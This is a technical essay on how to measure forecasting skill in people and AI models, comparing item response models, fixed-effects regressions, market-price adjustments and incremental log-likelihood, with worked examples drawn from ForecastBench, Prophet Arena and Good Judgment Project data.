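| Days left | Forecaster of average ability | Forecaster one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 64% | 78% |
| 10 | 83% | 91% |
| 0 | 88% | 95% |

An 80% forecast for an event that later happens is evidence of above-average ability if it was made 60 days ahead, but of slightly below-average ability if it was made 10 days ahead. Both forecasts get an ordinary Brier score of 0.04.

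The model fitted the tournament data fairly well. When Merkle and colleagues removed 30% of the forecasts and predicted them from the rest, the model explained 43% of the variance. A model with only question effects explained about 15%, and one with only forecaster effects about 5%. All but one of the questions became easier as they approached resolution.

They also tested whether the ability estimates were repeatable by estimating some forecasters' ability from ten forecasts each, then again from 66 new ones. The two estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for standardised Brier scores and 0.48 for ordinary ones. But the test compared each method's results only with its own later results, so it shows that the ability estimate is stable, not that it measures skill. A forecaster's habit of making extreme forecasts could also produce a stable estimate.

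This matters because the estimate does reward extreme forecasts. As Merkle and colleagues acknowledge, it isn't proper. Ability depends on a weighted sum of the converted forecasts, so a forecaster who believes an event has probability q and reports f expects a contribution proportional to

q × z(f) + (1 − q) × z(1 − f) = (2q − 1) × z(f),

where z is the probit conversion. If q is above 50%, this keeps rising as f approaches 100%. Someone who believes 70% expects 0.21 from an honest report and 0.93 from reporting 99%.

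The tournament data show the same effect. The person with the highest estimated ability often gave extreme forecasts, while the person with the best Brier score avoided extreme errors. Across all 241 people, the rank correlation between ability and average Brier score was only −0.43 (negative because lower Brier scores are better). The correlation with the median Brier score was stronger, at −0.84, because a few very bad forecasts hardly affect a median.

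### A model tied to the Brier score

Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, addressed this by modelling the score that the forecasters had been told to minimise. They rounded each forecast to the nearest of six values from 0% to 100%, which leaves six possible Brier scores on a yes-or-no question: 0, 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 and 1. The probability that forecaster i gets score s_k on question j is

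P(s_ij = s_k) = exp[a_j(1 − s_k)(θ_i − b_j − ρ_k)] / Σ_m exp[a_j(1 − s_m)(θ_i − b_j − ρ_m)].

The symbols θ, a and b again stand for ability, discrimination and difficulty. The term ρ_k adjusts for how common each score is and is the same for every question. The sum in the denominator makes the six probabilities add up to 1. As ability rises, good scores become more likely relative to bad ones, and this happens faster on questions with higher discrimination.

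When the probabilities for all of a forecaster's answers are multiplied together, the scores affect the ability estimate only through the sum

Σ a_j × s_ij,

which is the forecaster's Brier scores weighted by discrimination. An evaluator who already knows the discriminations therefore doesn't need the full model to rank people who answered the same questions.

Bo and colleagues applied the model to 88,540 forecasts that the same 241 people made on 157 questions. The model's ability estimates separated superforecasters from the rest by 2.09 standard deviations, compared with 1.55 for Brier scores. The Good Judgment Project had chosen the superforecasters by their Brier scores in the same tournament, which weakens this evidence.

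Bo and colleagues ran a better test on 130 of these people who also took part in the tournament's fourth year. They checked how well each measure from the first three years predicted the forecasters' Brier scores in the fourth.

| Measure from the first three years | Share of variance in fourth-year Brier scores explained |
|---|---|
| Merkle and colleagues' ability estimate | 7% |
| Average Brier score | 37% |
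| Bo and colleagues' ability estimate | 39% |
| All three together | 42% |

Their model did best, but it only slightly outperformed a plain average. Only 8% of the possible answers in their main dataset were missing, so differences in question difficulty could barely distort the averages. The model might help more where people answered very different questions. Merkle and colleagues' estimate did poorly in this test, although it was highly repeatable in their own, which suggests that much of what it measured was forecasting style.

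Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that skill estimates that accounted for when people forecast outperformed simpler methods over two seasons of a geopolitical tournament. Bo and colleagues' model ignores timing, so it may overrate people who wait until the answer is nearly clear.

Discrimination weights also have the weakness of depending on how a question turned out. The model fitted 22 of the 157 questions poorly, and their average discrimination was only 0.3, compared with 2.29 for all questions. The 22 included 13 of the 32 questions on which the status quo changed, but only 7 of the 120 on which it held. Bo and colleagues regard surprising outcomes as poor evidence of skill, which is reasonable when nobody could have foreseen them. But if the weights are low whenever something changes, forecasters can gain by underestimating the chance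 of change.

Suppose a question will get a weight of 0.3 if the status quo changes and 2.3 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance of change is 30% gets the best expected weighted Brier score by reporting

(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 2.3) = 5%.

The weighted score is therefore not proper, for the same reason as a score that gives "yes" and "no" equal weight. Forecasters who don't know about the weighting can't exploit it, but it will still favour those who habitually predict no change.

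Bo and colleagues also tested the model on simulated data with missing answers. With complete data, the correlation between true and estimated ability was 0.97. It was still 0.88 when they removed 80% of the answers at random, and 0.85 when weaker forecasters skipped more questions. However, the simulated forecasters didn't pick questions that were easy for them personally, so the test doesn't show that the model can correct for people who stick to subjects they know.

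### Quantile forecasts and the Forecasting Proficiency Test

Tournaments take months to identify good forecasters. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour alternative that combines forecasting questions with tests of abilities such as Bayesian reasoning (correctly updating a probability given new evidence). The one-hour test explains 75% of the variance in people's forecasting accuracy.

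Some forecasting questions ask for quantiles of an unknown number instead of a probability. A person forecasting food price inflation, for example, gives five figures, and should think there is a 5% chance that the true value will be below the first, a 25% chance that it will be below the second, and so on for 50%, 75% and 95%. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compared this format with ordinary probability questions. In simulations, recovering forecasters' skill took fewer quantile questions than probability questions.

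Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, presented an item response model for these answers in July 2025. Their data came from 1,194 people and 32 questions on subjects including finance, politics and energy. They first put all the questions on a common scale:

Y = (forecast − actual value) / historical standard deviation of the series.

If food price inflation has a historical standard deviation of 3 percentage points, a forecast of 4% when the answer is 2.5% gives Y = 0.5. The model for person j's answer to question i at quantile q is

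Y_jiq ~ Student's t(μ_iq, σ_ji, df_i), with μ_iq = b_i + Q_q d_i and σ_ji = σ_i / e^(a_i θ_j).

Student's t is a bell-shaped distribution that makes extreme values more likely than the normal distribution does, and df_i controls how much more likely. Its centre, μ_iq, is the expected error at that quantile. It combines an error that everyone shares, b_i, with the product of the usual spacing between quantiles, d_i, and a constant for each quantile, Q_q. Ability affects only the spread around that centre, σ_ji. On a question with a difficulty σ_i of 0.6 and a discrimination a_i of 0.5, the spread is 0.36 for someone with an ability of 1 and 0.99 for someone with an ability of −1.

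In a preregistered test of the model's predictions, Setti and colleagues estimated ability from three waves of the study and used it to predict accuracy in the first and last waves. They concluded that ability predicted accuracy in these other waves well, and that the estimates were less uncertain than those from S-scores, a proper scoring rule for quantile forecasts.

The model measures how close a forecast is to the expected forecast, which can differ from the truth. Suppose the expected median forecast on a question is too high by 0.8 standard deviations. Someone who makes the same mistake is at the centre of the distribution, which raises their estimated ability, while someone whose median is correct is 0.8 standard deviations from the centre, which may lower theirs. The method can still predict accuracy among ordinary people, because those whose answers are far from everyone else's are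 usually wrong. But it would be a poor way to score an AI system that knew more than the people used to fit the model.

Item response models can also help evaluators choose which tests to give. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) uses them to select the most informative cognitive tests for each person and to decide how many to give. Forecasting questions are harder to select this way because, as Merkle and colleagues note, evaluators can't reuse a question after its outcome is known. One solution is to predict the difficulty of new questions from their features. *Inverse Suitability* (2026), which covers estimating riders' skill and the difficulty of their conditions, describes established models that do this. For forecasts, useful features might include the subject, the time left and the distance between the current value and the threshold.

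### Prophet Arena's weights

Prophet Arena, a benchmark for AI forecasters, offers a version of Bo and colleagues' approach. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) used the benchmark to test 23 AI models on 1,367 events from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. Each event could include several yes-or-no questions, such as whether each of several teams would win a championship. All the models received the same news reports and market prices.

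Prophet Arena's *PM-RANK* describes the benchmark's software package, which sorts the scores into six bins by default and estimates an ability for each forecaster and a difficulty and discrimination for each event. The package can then calculate an average Brier score weighted by discrimination. If an AI model scores 0.04 on an event with a discrimination of 2 and 0.30 on one with a discrimination of 0.5, its weighted average is (2 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.30)/2.5 = 0.092, compared with an unweighted average of 0.17.

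According to Prophet Arena, this weighted score matches the ranking from the full item response model more closely than the package's other measures do. This is expected because ability in Bo and colleagues' model depends on exactly this weighted sum. The agreement confirms that the weighted score is a good shortcut, but it doesn't show that either ranking is better than one based on plain Brier scores. Yang and colleagues used unweighted scores for their main results.

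Users of the package should check which numbers they use as weights. Its reference page, Prophet Arena's *src.pm_rank.model.irt*, lists difficulties first in the function's output and discriminations second, but the example in the package description treats the first output as the discriminations. If the reference page is right, a user who copies the example will weight events by their difficulties, and these can be negative.

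The default bins may also be too wide to distinguish similar AI models. With six evenly spaced bins, Brier scores of 0.11 and 0.14 can count as the same result. The average scores of the five AI models that Yang and colleagues highlight range only from 0.184 to 0.219. The package can instead set the bins from the observed scores, which should preserve more of these differences.

### Few forecasters and unstable weights

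Estimating a question's discrimination means measuring how steeply responses rise with ability across the forecasters who answered it. If abilities and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the estimated slope is about 1/√n for n forecasters, or 0.06 with 241 people and 0.21 with 23 AI models. With 23 models, a question whose true discrimination is 0.3 would get a negative estimate about one time in 13. The real error is larger, because the abilities are also estimates and AI models from the same company tend to make similar mistakes.

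Merkle and colleagues' model has four parameters for each question. If it were fitted to one forecast per question from each of 23 AI models, there would be fewer than six forecasts per parameter.

Discrimination estimates can be unstable even with hundreds of people. Bo and colleagues fitted their model again to a larger dataset of 393 forecasters and 244 questions. For the 87 questions in both datasets, the two sets of difficulty estimates correlated at 0.93, but the discrimination estimates correlated at only 0.70. The two analyses shared 205 forecasters, so estimates from independent groups would probably agree less. When Setti and colleagues checked whether their questions' properties were stable over time, they fixed every discrimination at 1 because estimating discrimination reliably requires more people.

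Wrong weights can substantially change a forecaster's ability estimate. In the earlier example, the estimate was 0.56 with discriminations of 0.5 and 1.5, but it would be 0.80 if both discriminations were 1.

An evaluator can check the weights by splitting the forecasters into two random halves, estimating the discriminations in each half and correlating them across questions. The same check works for abilities if the evaluator splits the questions instead. *Beyond Brier* applied this kind of check to a measure of how much each forecaster adds to market prices. The correlation between halves was 0.22, against 0.87 for Brier scores, and the paper concludes that the measure is too noisy to rank forecasters. If the discriminations correlate weakly between halves, the evaluator can estimate one value for each class of question or pull the estimates towards a common value.

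### Linked outcomes

Item response models usually assume that a forecaster's errors on different questions are unrelated after accounting for ability and question effects. When one event decides many questions, a lucky guess about that event can inflate the forecaster's estimated ability.

Suppose a test has 60 questions, 20 of which depend on the same election. Skill has a discrimination of 0.3 on all 60 questions. Forecasters also lean towards one candidate or the other, regardless of their skill, and this lean has an effect of 0.8 on the 20 election questions. A model with one ability per forecaster will mostly measure whichever trait explains more of the variation. Skill contributes 60 × 0.3² = 5.4 and the political lean contributes 20 × 0.8² = 12.8, so the estimated "ability" will mainly show who guessed the right winner. The election questions will also get high discriminations, which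 gives that guess even more weight.

Fixed effects would give the election questions the same weight as the others, reducing the influence of the lucky guess. To keep the item response model, an evaluator can add a separate term for each forecaster's lean on each major event, or use only one question per event when estimating the weights. Bootstrapping whole events gives more realistic error bars, but it can't correct weights that reflect the wrong trait.

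### A scale with no common questions

Like fixed effects, an item response model can't show which of two groups of forecasters is better if the groups share no questions and no bridging forecasters link them.

The software may still produce ability estimates. If it assumes that all abilities come from one distribution with a mean of 0, it will place both groups around that mean. Superforecasters who answered only questions from 2024 and AI models that answered only questions from 2026 would then appear about equally good on average, whatever their true skill. Fixing one AI model's ability at 0, as Metaculus does with GPT-4o, makes the scale easier to read but doesn't link groups that share neither questions nor forecasters.

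Merkle and colleagues suggest giving newcomers some practice questions that everyone else has answered, or relying on a core of forecasters who answer every question. Practice questions with known outcomes are unsuitable for AI models, which may have seen the answers in training. The remaining options are shared live questions and bridging forecasters, who cause the same problems here as in a fixed-effects regression. An item response model needs even more overlap than the regression does, because it has to match both the average and the spread of ability in the two groups.

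### Questions that favour people or AI

Giving each forecaster a single ability implies that everyone finds the same questions hard, which is doubtful when the forecasters include both people and AI systems. A question that requires reading a long table of past values may separate careful people from careless ones, while every AI model reads the whole table. If most of the forecasters are human, the question will get a high discrimination estimate even though it is little help in identifying the best AI model.

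Such differences can decide who wins the comparison. Suppose the average Brier scores are as follows:

| | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Data-series questions | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Political questions | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Equal mix | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Three-quarters data series | 0.165 | 0.145 |
| Three-quarters political | 0.135 | 0.155 |

Neither side is better in general, and the person who chooses the mix of questions chooses the winner.

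Test designers call this differential item functioning. They look for it in an exam by comparing students from two groups who have the same overall ability and checking whether one group does better on a particular question. This comparison works badly on a single forecasting question, because luck in the outcome can decide which group does better.

The evaluator should therefore test whole classes of questions, chosen before the outcomes are known. A simple test adds one term to the fixed-effects regression:

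score = forecaster effect + question effect + γ × (AI forecaster) × (data-series question) + error.

The last term applies only when an AI system answers a data-series question. In the table, γ is (0.14 − 0.18) − (0.16 − 0.12) = −0.08, so relative to people, AI models do 0.08 better on data-series questions than on political ones. The evaluator can calculate a confidence interval by bootstrapping whole events, and should correct for the number of classes tested. People and AI models must have answered many of the same questions in each class, or γ may reflect differences between the questions.

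This test can show that some classes of question favour AI more than others, but not that every question favours AI, because a constant advantage can't be told apart from higher ability. If some classes do favour AI more, the evaluator should report a separate result for each class or decide on a mix that matches the questions people care about. Removing the classes that favour one side would let the evaluator choose the winner.

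AI models can also differ in more than one kind of ability. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested language models on questions about simulated worlds. On yes-or-no questions, more capable models forecast better, with a rank correlation of 0.45 between capability and accuracy across 27 models. When asked for a full range of values for the same worlds, more capable models did worse at long horizons, with a correlation of −0.42. The paper attributes this to errors about unusually high values, which a score based on a single threshold can miss. A single ability estimate from both kinds of question would hide the reversal.

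### When the extra complexity is worthwhile

Fixed effects are the better default for comparing a few dozen AI models. They require only one number per question, keep comparisons in Brier score units, and don't give less weight to questions with surprising outcomes. An item response model is more attractive when hundreds of forecasters have answered overlapping sets of questions, and when the purpose is to find talented people or choose informative questions for a future test.

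Weighting questions by discrimination also helps only if discriminations vary considerably. *Item Response Scaling Laws* found little variation on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, with a standard deviation of 0.14. Weighting by discriminations this similar will hardly change a ranking.

Before adopting an item response model, an evaluator should test it against a fixed-effects regression on later questions. Both methods should estimate skill from the earlier data only, and the evaluator should compare how well they predict forecasters' ordinary Brier scores on a common set of new questions. Predicting the model's own ability estimates is not enough, as the contrast between Merkle and colleagues' repeatability test and the fourth-year results shows. If the item response model predicts no better, the simpler regression is preferable because its results are easier to explain and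 check.

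## Using market prices to measure difficulty

Fixed effects and item response models estimate a question's difficulty from the same forecasts the evaluator wants to score. When a question comes from a prediction market, the evaluator can use the market's error instead, as ForecastBench does on its tournament leaderboard.

A market price combines the judgement of many traders, so its error is usually small on questions that informed people could answer and large on questions that surprised nearly everyone. Subtracting the price's error from a forecaster's error requires no bridging models and, as in a matched comparison, removes much of the luck from the score.

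### Why copying the price scores zero

Let f be the forecast, m the market price and o the outcome. Subtracting the market's error from the forecaster's gives

(f − o)² − (m − o)² = (f − m)(f + m − 2o).

If f equals m, the result is zero whatever happens. Negative scores are better than the market's and positive ones are worse. (ForecastBench then adds a constant to everyone's score, which the figures in this section leave out unless they are on the Brier Index.)

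If the event's true probability is q, the expected score is (f − m)(f + m − 2q). This is negative only when q is closer to f than to m. Someone who sees a price of 20% and forecasts 30% therefore gains on average only if the true probability is above 25%. According to Dominus, ForecastBench subtracts all of the market's error so that forecasters can rank above the market only by outperforming it.

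### Two prices, ten days apart

ForecastBench measures difficulty with the market price on the day forecasts are due, but the price it shows forecasters in the prompt is from ten days earlier, when it builds the question set. Dominus compared the two prices on 3,175 resolved questions. The later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843, because traders had ten more days of news.

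A system that copies the price in its prompt therefore gets an average adjusted score of about +0.0076, slightly worse than zero. Bastani and colleagues point out that the system could do better by looking up the current price before submitting. So the score that shows no added skill is zero for a system with web access and about +0.0076 for one without.

### How much forecasters copy

In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 led the language models on ForecastBench's market questions, ahead of several newer models. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point.

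ForecastBench also runs its own models on identical questions with and without the market price, which shows how much seeing the price helps them. Of the 30 such runs in Dominus's analysis, 29 scored better with the price, by a median of 15.7 points on the Brier Index. The models' median score was 51.5 without the price, barely above the 50 for always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments to it made their forecasts worse.

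A result from the benchmark's first round shows the same thing. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best model in the original ForecastBench paper scored 0.109 on market questions with the price in its prompt, worse than the price alone, which scored 0.096. The paper's own system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, searches the news repeatedly and combines several forecasts. It scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it, so even a system that is more accurate than the price can benefit from having it.

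A forecaster can match the market price without copying it. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where a good independent forecast would also be close to the price. The superforecasters also had the prices, and mentioned them in some of their written explanations. A system's own explanations are better evidence of copying. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched the market's accuracy on American interest rate decisions. According to the system's explanation for one forecast, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

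Starting from the market price makes sense if the only goal is the most accurate probability, but the resulting score is a poor predictor of how well the system would forecast a question with no market.

### Which of 527 entries beat the price

In August 2026, Dominus tested all 527 ForecastBench entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. The test resampled each entry's questions 2,000 times to check whether its average adjusted score differed from zero. Dominus corrected for the number of tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After this correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better.

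Two entries looked better before the correction:

| | Average adjusted score | 95% interval | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system of May 2026 | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 |

Two is also about what chance would produce. After excluding the 437 entries whose uncorrected intervals showed them losing to the market, 90 remain. If none of those 90 had a real advantage, 2.5% of them, or about two, would still appear to beat the market.

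Dominus argues that the uncorrected results for these two entries are fair to read because other people had already singled them out. This is convincing for the superforecasters, whom ForecastBench chose as its human standard before any questions resolved, but less so for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute drew attention to Cassi's system in July because it ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and the August test probably used many of the same outcomes. Any luck that helped Cassi in July would therefore count again. Cassi's result on questions that resolved after July would be better evidence.

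Some forecasters may be able to beat the market even though none had a significant lead after correction. A lone winner would have needed a p-value below 0.0001, and 2,000 resamples cannot produce one below 0.0005. The superforecasters' result also rests on only 57 resolved questions. Judging by the width of their interval, an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.0173 would require about 110 independent questions.

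Dominus describes the 442 losing entries as worse than the market price shown in their prompts, but an adjusted score of zero corresponds to the later, more accurate price. Some of the 442 may therefore have done no worse than the price they were shown. Even so, most entries on the published leaderboard did no better than a free public price. Of the 273 entries, 239 scored no better than the later price and 204 scored no better than the shown one.

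### When the market's error overstates difficulty

Subtracting the market's full error gives forecasters too much credit on hard questions, because the average ForecastBench entry's error rises by only about two thirds as much as the market's. Dominus gets this figure, 0.674, by dividing the covariance between forecasters' and the market's errors (0.0147) by the variance of the market's errors (0.0218).

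Cautious forecasts are one cause. Suppose the market gives an event a 10% chance and a cautious forecaster gives it 30%. If the event happens, the market's error is 0.81 and the forecaster's is 0.49, for an adjusted score of −0.32. If it doesn't, the errors are 0.01 and 0.09, and the adjusted score is +0.08. If the market's probability is right, one such event in ten happens on average, and the forecaster averages +0.04, which is worse than the market. But if three in ten happen by chance, the same forecasts average −0.04 and appear to beat the market.

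A set of questions with surprising outcomes therefore makes cautious forecasters look better than they are. The market's error was 0.100 on the superforecasters' questions, compared with 0.077 on all market questions. If the superforecasters' errors followed the average pattern, the adjustment would have given them 0.326 × 0.023, or about 0.008, of undeserved credit, which is almost half of their lead over the market.

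The true figure is probably smaller, because strong forecasters' errors follow the market's more closely. Dominus's own correction, which compares questions by their prices regardless of outcome, slightly increases the superforecasters' lead. The two calculations differ because the prices on the superforecasters' questions were not unusually close to 50%, so the high market error came largely from outcomes with low market prices. It is hard to tell from 57 questions whether the superforecasters foresaw those outcomes or were merely less confident than the market.

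An evaluator could subtract only two thirds of the market's error. This would be fairer to the average forecaster, but someone who copied the price would no longer score zero, and their score would depend on how hard their questions were.

### Why subtracting the price can't change the order

When all forecasters answer the same questions, subtracting the market's error has no effect on their ranking. Let S_fi be forecaster f's Brier score on question i, and let A_i be the market's. Then

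average of (S_fi − A_i) = average of S_fi − average of A_i.

The last term is the same for every forecaster, so subtracting it shifts all the scores by the same amount and doesn't change their order or the gaps between them. This is true however accurate the price is.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* checked this on 25 ForecastBench rounds and got identical rankings in every one. In the July 2024 round, the market price scored 0.069, better than all 130 versions of the models. The best version, GPT-4o with the market price in its prompt, scored 0.100, and 14 of the top 15 versions had the price. Ranking the models by their "edge over the market" would have put the same price-assisted version first.

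Paleka and colleagues propose that benchmarks let systems see the human crowd's forecast and measure how much better they do than the crowd. On a shared set of questions, this would rank systems in the same order as plain Brier scores, but a score of zero would mean that a system did as well as the crowd. In the July 2024 round, it would have shown that every model did worse than the market.

When forecasters answer different questions, ranking them by Brier score can give a different order from ranking them by their score relative to the market's. If one forecaster scores 0.11 on questions where the market scores 0.12, and another scores 0.07 on questions where the market scores 0.05, the second has the better Brier score but only the first beats the market. Among 23 superforecasters who answered different selections of questions, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.36.

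### Measuring what a forecast adds

A forecaster can score worse than the market price and still provide information that the price lacks. Suppose an event's true probability is 70%, the market price is 60% and an AI system forecasts 85%. The market price is closer to the true probability, but a weighted average with two thirds of the weight on the market is about 68%, which is closer than either.

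Alur and colleagues found this pattern on 1,610 questions from actively traded prediction markets. Their system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111, but a blend of the two scored 0.106. The blend put about a third of its weight on the AI system, with a 95% interval of 12% to 47%. The questions come from 322 markets with five forecast dates each, so they provide less evidence than 1,610 independent questions would.

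Incremental log-likelihood measures this kind of contribution. The evaluator first converts each probability p to log odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), and then fits two logistic regressions to the outcomes:

- price only: log odds of "yes" = a + b × z_market
- price and forecast: log odds of "yes" = a′ + b′ × z_market + c × z_forecast

Each fitted regression gives a probability to every actual outcome. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities gives the regression's log-likelihood, LL. With N questions, the forecaster's contribution is

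ΔLL = (LL with price and forecast − LL with price only) / N.

The unit is the nat, which is based on natural logarithms. A forecaster who copies the price contributes zero, because the second regression has no more information than the first.

For example, if a market prices a large group of questions at 50% and half resolve "yes", the average log-likelihood using the price alone is ln 0.5 = −0.693. If a forecaster can sort the questions into two equal groups, one in which 60% resolve "yes" and one in which 40% do, the average improves to −0.673, a contribution of 0.020 nats. A split of 71% and 29% would contribute about 0.09 nats, while a split of 52.4% and 47.6% would contribute only 0.001.

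The regression rescales the forecasts, so an overconfident forecaster gets as much credit as a well-calibrated one who ranks the questions the same way. Even a forecaster who is reliably wrong can get credit, because c can be negative. The evaluator should therefore also report a proper score.

Adding any variable to a regression, even random numbers, improves its fit to the data. The average ΔLL for a useless forecast is therefore about 1/(2N), which is 0.002 for 250 questions and 0.018 for 28. The evaluator has to subtract this amount before comparing forecasters who answered different numbers of questions.

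### Models and superforecasters

In June 2026, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* applied this measure to 370,972 ForecastBench forecasts from the 25 rounds held between July 2024 and May 2026.

| | Before correction | After subtracting 1/(2N) |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own model runs | 0.0046 | 0.0012 |
| Superforecasters, average individual | 0.109 | 0.091 |
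| Superforecasters, median forecast | 0.126 | 0.117 |

The models' contribution did not grow as newer models replaced older ones. In the July 2024 round, giving models the market price improved their Brier scores by about 0.033 but barely changed their contribution, as one would expect if the models were mainly moving their forecasts closer to that price.

Vaticinus Research, which published the paper, develops its own forecasting systems, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that ordinary models add little. However, the forecasts and its code are public.

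The near-zero result for models is the better supported of the two findings. It is based on many rounds, and a separate check on the July 2024 round also gave a contribution close to zero. That check fitted the regressions on half of the questions and tested them on the other half.

The superforecasters' figure comes from one round in which 23 people answered about 28 market questions each, which is too few for the same check. On the same 56 questions, the superforecasters contributed 0.087 nats more than the models, but the 95% interval ran from 0.004 to 0.177.

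The superforecasters may also have benefited from newer information. The paper gives the market's Brier score on their 56 questions as 0.131, while Dominus reports 0.100 for the due-date price on 57 questions from the same round. The paper therefore appears to have used the older price that forecasters were shown. The superforecasters beat that price by 0.044 but the due-date price by only 0.017, so much of their apparent contribution may come from ten more days of news, which many of the models couldn't search for.

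Cassi's later result is compatible with the June estimate because that estimate is an average for ordinary models with standard prompts, whereas Cassi's system retrieves recent information and combines forecasts from several models. The paper found a larger contribution, 0.0040 nats, from systems that outside teams had built with research tools, but this advantage almost disappeared without their best round. The paper's data ended two weeks after the date of Cassi's May version, so few of that system's questions could have resolved. Incremental log-likelihood is also too noisy to show whether one system is an exception. When the paper estimated each model's contribution from two random halves of the questions, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.09.

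### Thin markets and biased prices

A market with few traders can have an inaccurate price for weeks. Suppose the true probability is 80% but the market price is still 50%. A forecaster who says 80% has an expected adjusted score of −0.09, four times Cassi's average lead, and could get that score by reading one news story that no trader had acted on. An entry with many such questions will look better than an equally skilled entry whose questions come from busy markets.

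The same AI system can beat one kind of market and lose to another. The system that lost to the price on actively traded markets beat it on 76 ForecastBench market questions, by 0.075 to 0.097. Alur and colleagues limited the first set to markets open for at least a week with at least 5,000 contracts traded. ForecastBench's "market" questions also include forecasts from Metaculus, where nobody trades, and prices from Manifold, which uses play money. The subjects and dates differed too, so market quality may not explain the whole reversal. An evaluator should still record how many people traded and how much, set a minimum level of trading before the questions resolve, and report results separately for each platform.

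Busy markets can also be biased. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about one million questions and contracts from four platforms. The crowds' forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they had systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. A forecaster who knows about such a bias can beat the price by correcting it, without knowing anything new about the event. This improves the forecasts, but the advantage would disappear if traders learned to correct the bias too.

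Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that prediction markets cover only a small sample of questions of general interest. For questions without a market price, evaluators need base rates or one of the statistical adjustments.

### Prices that already reflect AI trading

If people trade on an AI system's forecasts, the price moves towards those forecasts and the system's measured advantage over the market shrinks, even though its forecasts are just as accurate. Suppose an event's true probability is 70%, the AI forecasts 68% and the market price is 60%. The AI's expected adjusted score is 0.02² − 0.10² = −0.0096. If trading on the forecast then moves the price to 67%, the same forecast has an expected score of 0.02² − 0.03² = −0.0005, so the AI loses almost all of its measured advantage.

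*Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that many of the most profitable accounts on Polymarket appear to be automated, and that traders made about $40 million there in a year by exploiting pricing inefficiencies. We can't tell from this how much the prices reflect AI forecasts, because a bot can profit from speed or from inconsistent prices without forecasting anything. But Alur and colleagues expect that widely available AI forecasters could make later questions in financial markets harder.

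This matters most for comparisons across years. If AI trading made prices more accurate between 2024 and 2026, the superforecasters were compared with a less accurate market than the newest AI systems are, and market-adjusted scores understate how much AI has improved. An evaluator can check for this by scoring the same simple base-rate rule against the market in both years, on the same kind of questions with the same time left until they resolve. If the market's lead over the rule has grown, market prices have probably become more accurate, and a forecaster from 2026 is probably more skilled than one from 2024 with the same adjusted score.

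## How calm and turbulent periods change scores

The same forecaster can do well one year and badly the next, because some forecasting habits work only while the world changes little. A regime is a period or domain in which events follow a stable pattern. In a calm regime, governments, laws and prices mostly stay close to where they were, while in a turbulent one, changes are larger or more frequent. An evaluation that covers only one kind of regime gives little idea of how its forecasters would do in the other.

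### Forecasting 3% when the true rate is 30%

Suppose a test asks whether things will change within a month, and 3% of them do. A forecaster who always says 3% has an expected Brier score of 0.03 × 0.97² + 0.97 × 0.03² = 0.029. Then a crisis begins, and the share that change rises to 30%.

| | 3% of things change | 30% of things change |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 3% | 0.029 | 0.283 |
| Always says 30% | 0.102 | 0.210 |
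| Adapts to the rate | 0.029 | 0.210 |

The forecaster who always says 3% now scores almost ten times worse. Most of the increase is unavoidable, because even someone who knows the new rate scores 0.210. The remaining 0.073, or (0.30 − 0.03)², comes from failing to adapt.

The forecaster who adapts and the one who never does have identical scores in the calm column. A calm test period therefore can't show which forecasters would adapt, no matter how many questions it includes.

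Real forecasters also don't know when a regime has ended. Someone who gives a 5% chance that the turbulent regime has begun should forecast 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 30%, or about 4.4%. If things are still calm, this caution worsens the expected score by only 0.0002 per question. A change is ten times as likely in the turbulent regime, so after seeing one, the forecaster should raise the 5% to about 34% and forecast about 12%. After a second change, the forecast should be about 26%. If the first change was a fluke, the 12% forecast worsens the expected score by about 0.009 per question until the forecaster lowers it again. So during a calm period, a forecaster who adapts quickly can look like one who overreacts to the news.

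A few turbulent questions in a mostly calm test aren't enough to detect the adapter's lead of 0.073, which takes about 90 independent questions from the turbulent regime. If only 5% of the questions come from that regime, the whole test needs almost 2,000. It often needs even more, because turbulent questions that share a cause, such as one financial crisis, aren't independent.

### When the mix of questions decides the winner

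Suppose forecaster S relies on the status quo and forecaster K watches for change. S has an average Brier score of 0.04 on calm questions and 0.24 on turbulent ones. K scores 0.05 and 0.20.

| Share of calm questions | S | K | Better forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.050 | 0.0575 | S |
| 90% | 0.060 | 0.065 | S |
| 80% | 0.080 | 0.080 | Tie |
| 60% | 0.120 | 0.110 | K |
| 50% | 0.140 | 0.125 | K |

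Subtracting one difficulty number per question can't show which of two forecasters is better. If both answered the same questions, the subtraction changes their scores by the same amount, so which one scores higher still depends on the mix of calm and turbulent periods.

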